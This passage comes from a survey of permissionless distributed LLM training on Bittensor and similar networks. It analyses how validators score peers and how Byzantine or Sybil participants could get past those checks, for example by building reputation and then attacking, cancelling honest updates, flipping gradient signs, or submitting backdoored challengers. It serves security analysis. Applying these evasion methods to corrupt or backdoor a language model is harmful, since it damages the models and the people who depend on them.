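| Teutonic | Anyone | Whether a new model beats the current best | Whoever compares the models |

### Gauntlet

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2025) introduced Gauntlet, a system that scores participants (peers) and pays them for useful work. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards contributions to AI projects with its own currency, TAO. In Gauntlet's first run, peers trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could register, with any hardware.

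Ordinary internet connections are too slow for exchanging full gradients at every step, so the peers send compressed pseudo-gradients. In this run, each peer kept a running sum of its gradients and sent only the largest components. A round works as follows:

1. Each peer trains on data that include a portion assigned to it alone. It uploads its pseudo-gradient to cloud storage within a short time window.
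2. The validator runs fast checks on many peers. It penalises missing or late uploads, wrong formats, and peers whose copy of the model is more than about three updates out of step. To test the last point, it compares two parameters from each block of the model.
3. For five randomly chosen peers, it measures how much each pseudo-gradient Δ lowers the loss on random data, L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ), where θ is the current model and β is a small step size.
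4. It ranks the five and updates their long-run ratings, using a system designed for multiplayer games.
5. It repeats the measurement on each peer's assigned data and records whether the loss fell more there than on the random data.
6. It multiplies each peer's rating by this record and names the 15 peers with the highest scores. All peers then average the pseudo-gradients of those 15.

The validator scores contributions much as Zeno's server does, without recomputing them. The long-run rating is necessary because the fall in loss varies greatly from round to round, even for a peer that always works the same way. Rankings within a round are more consistent.

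Step 5 targets peers that copy someone else's upload or register twice and submit the same work under both names. The record is a running average μ of each round's result, which is +1 if the assigned data come out ahead in the comparison and −1 otherwise. If an honest peer's assigned data come out ahead 80% of the time, its μ tends towards 0.6. A copier's data come out ahead about half the time, so its μ and its score both tend towards zero. Each failed fast check multiplies μ by 0.75, so eight failures in a row reduce it to a tenth of its previous value.

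Gauntlet's loss comparison is a weaker defence against Sybil attacks than BTARD's probation, in which every identity has to produce exact gradients. The comparison shows only which of two falls in loss is larger, so a peer might pass by copying a good pseudo-gradient and training briefly on its own data. If that works, one computer can support more identities than the argument about compute shares allows.

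The payment formula also discourages splitting a machine between identities. It subtracts the lowest score from each peer's score and squares the result, so if two identities sharing a machine each scored half as much, together they would earn about half as much as a single peer. This doesn't deter an attacker who wants influence rather than money, because each of the 15 selected peers has the same weight in the average.

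Lidin and colleagues do not verify peers' work by recomputing it, because they want peers to improve on the standard training script, for instance by processing more data, and a recomputation check would reject such improvements as false. In the first half of the run, the loss fell faster than in a conventional run with the standard amount of data, which suggests that some peers did more than the script required. The finished model scored about the same as the conventionally trained one on three benchmarks.

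At most five of the 15 contributions in a round have just been tested for their effect on the loss. The other ten or more are included because of the peers' past records. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may miss some malicious behaviour, and that a peer may do damage with a single bad upload before its rating falls. To limit the damage from a single upload, the peers scale every pseudo-gradient to the same length before averaging. They then keep only the sign of each entry in the average, so every parameter moves up or down by the same small amount.

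The controlled tests of the ratings used mild cases. One simulated peer processed twice as much data as usual, and another was three steps behind. The ratings distinguished both from an ordinary peer, but neither was designed to deceive the validator.

### Covenant-72B and the missing theorem

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used Gauntlet to train a model 60 times as large on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). They expected each peer to have at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, so the network was open only to people with a server of that class. On average, 24.4 peers were active in a round, and the validator included 16.9 of them, out of a maximum of 20.

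At least 70 registered identities contributed over the run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identity can pass to a new owner. But one owner can hold several identities, so there may have been fewer than 70 independent owners.

In each round, a peer trains its copy of the model for 30 steps, which takes 20 minutes. The pseudo-gradient is the difference between the model before and after those steps. From every block of 4,096 parameters, the peer sends only the 64 largest changes, rounded to two bits each, and carries most of the remainder over to the next round. This makes the upload more than 146 times smaller. Exchanging the updates took 70 seconds per round on average.

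The peers then scale the pseudo-gradients relative to their median length, so that no single long vector can dominate, and take the plain mean.

Compression alone would rule out some classical alternatives. Each peer sends a value for one parameter in 64 and effectively zero for the rest. With 17 peers, the coordinate-wise median would be zero for every parameter selected by fewer than nine peers, which is probably nearly every parameter. The trimmed mean has a similar problem. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) calls it an open question whether these two rules keep their guarantees for large language models.

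Scaling by length limits how far one contributor can move the average, but not in which direction. Suppose 12 of 17 contributors are honest, every vector has length 1 after scaling, and any two honest vectors have a cosine of 0.1. The honest vectors then have a sum of length √(12 + 132 · 0.1), or about 5.0. The five attackers, 29% of the contributors, would cancel this sum almost exactly and stop training if each sent a vector of length 1 in the opposite direction.

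Those five vectors would raise the loss, so the validator would mark them down once it had scored them. The design's security therefore depends on the selection of contributors, which no one-half theorem covers. The plain mean is not robust at any fixed adversarial share. The median length has a breakdown point of one half among the selected contributors, but it protects only the scale of the update.

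An honest validator that recognised Byzantine applicants could in principle keep the run safe even if they were the majority. A dishonest one could fill every place with its accomplices, however few of the applicants they were. The closest theoretical analysis is that of Zeno, which scores every gradient at every step on trusted data. Gauntlet scores only a few at a time and relies on reputation for the others, so a peer can work honestly until it has a high rating and then attack.

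The finished model shows that this arrangement can work when nobody mounts a serious attack. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres on almost twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judged that such a model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned by 2026.

### Who controls the validators

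Bittensor's validators must deposit tokens, which they may lose if they behave dishonestly. A procedure called Yuma consensus combines several validators' scores to determine what each peer earns. In the 2025 version of Gauntlet, however, the validator with the largest deposit alone supplied the list of contributors and the saved copies of the model. Lidin and colleagues chose this for simplicity and wrote that later versions could share out both tasks.

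A validator can control an open training run without holding a majority of any resource. If four validators hold 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% of the deposits, the one with 30% picks the contributors.

The people who can change the network's software have more authority than the validators, and a dispute about them ended Covenant AI's work on Bittensor in April 2026. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), three people jointly manage the network's upgrades. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled all three. He also alleged that Steeves had suspended payments to Covenant's projects and sold tokens to pressure the company. Steeves also co-wrote the Gauntlet paper.

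Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend payments and that the sales were small. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) noted that he did not address the claim about upgrades. Dare's allegation remains unproven, but no aggregation rule can limit the kind of control it describes.

Steeves also announced a scheme that ties control of a project to how long its owners lock up their tokens. TAO Times' *From crisis to conviction* reports an objection that disgruntled participants could use it to depose a project's owner.

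Teutonic has replaced Covenant on the network's subnet 3. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* describes it as a complete rebuild by Steeves, begun within days of Covenant's departure. Participants train the best model so far on their own machines and submit the result as a challenger, and the network doesn't combine their gradients. A challenger becomes the new best model if it lowers the loss by a statistically robust margin. According to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, such a contest ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026 and produced a ten-billion-parameter model, with 203 of the 2,163 challengers winning.

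A majority of bad participants can't outvote a good challenger in such a contest, so the one-half bound on workers doesn't apply. The drawbacks resemble those of LiD-FL. The 1,960 losing challengers added nothing to the model, so most of the training runs were wasted. A challenger with a backdoor can also still win, because the comparison measures only the loss. The best model by the organisers' final measure was winner number 191, so none of the 12 later winners improved on it.

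The next model is much larger. *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* (greyAll) describes a starting point with 110 billion parameters, all set to random values.

### Approving participants in advance

INTELLECT-1 and Consilience avoided the problem of open membership by admitting only participants the organisers had approved. INTELLECT-1 ran on up to 14 machines with eight H100 GPUs each. Consilience, a Psyche Foundation project, was still under way when Lidin and colleagues compared the runs in March 2026. Its figures are for the model from its first run.

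| Model | Who could take part | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved participants | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Meta only | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 65.6% |

Random guessing would score 25% on MMLU. The table shows that open membership does not necessarily prevent a good result, but it provides little evidence about security because the models also differ in size, data and training method.

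Approving participants makes Sybil attacks much harder, since an outsider can't gain a majority by generating keys or renting GPUs. The organisers can base the assumption of an honest majority on what they know about the participants. But the network then depends on the organisers' judgement and on the security of a few machines. In a run with 14 machines, an attacker who broke into seven would control half.

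### When each worker holds only some of the layers

All the runs above require each peer to hold the whole model, which is why Covenant-72B needed such expensive machines. Pipeline parallelism lowers this requirement by splitting the layers among workers. Workers that hold the same layers form a stage. Each stage sends its intermediate results, called activations, to the next stage, which sends back the gradients with respect to those activations.

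Robust aggregation can't protect the activations passed between stages, because honest workers' activations are supposed to differ. If eight workers in one stage process eight different batches of text, the next worker needs the activations for one particular batch, and the median of all eight sets would not match any of them. Ordinary gradients are different because training uses their average.

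IOTA, another Bittensor project, relies on recomputation instead. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a central coordinator that assigns layers to workers and directs the training. Validators pick a worker at random, repeat part of its work and compare the results. The worker doesn't know when a validator is checking its work. Validators accept results that are similar enough, so small distortions may pass.

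When workers with the same layers merge their results, IOTA gives each pair of workers one piece to average. Among 50 workers there are 1,225 pairs. If ten workers collude, 45 pieces, or about 4%, go to pairs with no honest member. With 25 colluders, the share is 24%. A mismatch within one pair doesn't show who lied, but a worker that disagrees with most of its partners stands out as long as most workers are honest. The check therefore still depends on fewer than half of the workers colluding, unless a validator repeats the work.

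Quinque and colleagues call their results preliminary. They tested compression on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and planned to start on the live network in June 2025.

SENTINEL, from Pluralis Research, uses trusted verifiers instead of recomputation. The verifiers measure how far each worker's result is from the running average of results in four ways, including the average gap between entries and the share of entries with opposite signs. They flag a worker that exceeds the threshold on any measure, and adjust the thresholds to keep false alarms rare.

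Dolatabadi and colleagues tested the method on a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 128 workers, arranged in 16 stages of eight. Two of the eight workers in each stage were malicious, but only a quarter of the attackers were active at any time. The F1 score in the table combines the share of attackers that the verifiers caught with the share of accused workers that were attackers. Without an attack, the final loss was about 3.82.

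| Attack | F1 score | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced by zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Subtle noise in activations | 100% | 3.83 | 7.68 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Subtle noise in gradients | 88% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Gradients with signs reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| 1% of gradient signs flipped | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

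Several of the F1 scores that Dolatabadi and colleagues report are below 90%, although they describe the scores as consistently above it. When three of eight workers were malicious and used a mixture of attacks, the scores were between 87% and 90%. For the largest model, which had four billion parameters and 176 workers, the score was 80% because the verifiers missed almost a third of the attackers. Even then, the final loss was only about 0.05 higher than without an attack.

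Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks too weak for SENTINEL to detect do little harm, and their convergence theorem bounds the error in proportion to the detection threshold. But flipping 1% of the signs raised the loss by 0.17, so the model gave the correct next token about 16% less probability on average. These runs lasted only 5,000 steps, so they don't show what such an attack would do over a full training run.

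SENTINEL did well against an attacker who knew the method and kept the same running averages as the verifiers. Coordinated attacks were a greater problem. When more than about 60% of the malicious workers attacked together, false alarms increased, which can lead the network to ban honest workers.

The requirement of an honest majority in every stage is also harder to meet in an open network than in the experiments, where Dolatabadi and colleagues placed exactly two malicious workers in each stage. If 32 malicious workers in a network of 128 were distributed among the 16 stages at random, any given stage would have about an 11% chance of receiving four or more, which would leave its eight workers without an honest majority. The chance of this happening in at least one stage is more than 80%.

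The paper's lemma for random assignment allows at most

b ≤ dp/2 − p · √((d/2) · ln(p/ε))

malicious workers, where p is the number of stages, d the number of workers in each, and ε the accepted risk of losing a majority somewhere. With 16 stages of eight and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is negative, so the lemma guarantees nothing. For it to allow a malicious share of 25%, each stage would need 60 workers, or 960 in all.

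Besides cheaper hardware, developers have another reason to divide a model by layers, which is that no participant then holds the complete model, as *Agora* (2026) points out in describing an open network for consumer GPUs. But someone could still join many times and collect the layers one by one. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes random transformations between the stages to prevent this. Keeping the model secret this way again assumes that most participants are honest. So far the evidence comes only from simulations on a single machine.

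### How close the tests have come to one half

None of these developers reports testing a large run with an adversarial share close to one half. The Covenant-72B report contains no experiment with a fixed share of attackers. SENTINEL's tests used trusted verifiers and had up to 37.5% malicious workers in a stage.

The live runs provide only indirect evidence about attacks. Lidin and colleagues write that scaling the pseudo-gradients greatly reduced the influence of Byzantine peers in practice, but they don't say how many there were or what they sent. In the Covenant-72B run, the validator left out, on average, 7.5 of 24.4 submissions per round, or 31%. These include submissions from honest peers who had poor results or were left out because all 20 places were taken, so the percentage doesn't measure attacks.

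BTARD's test came closer to one half, with 31 Byzantine machines out of 64, but it used a language model with only about 18 million parameters. Covenant-72B is about 4,000 times as large.
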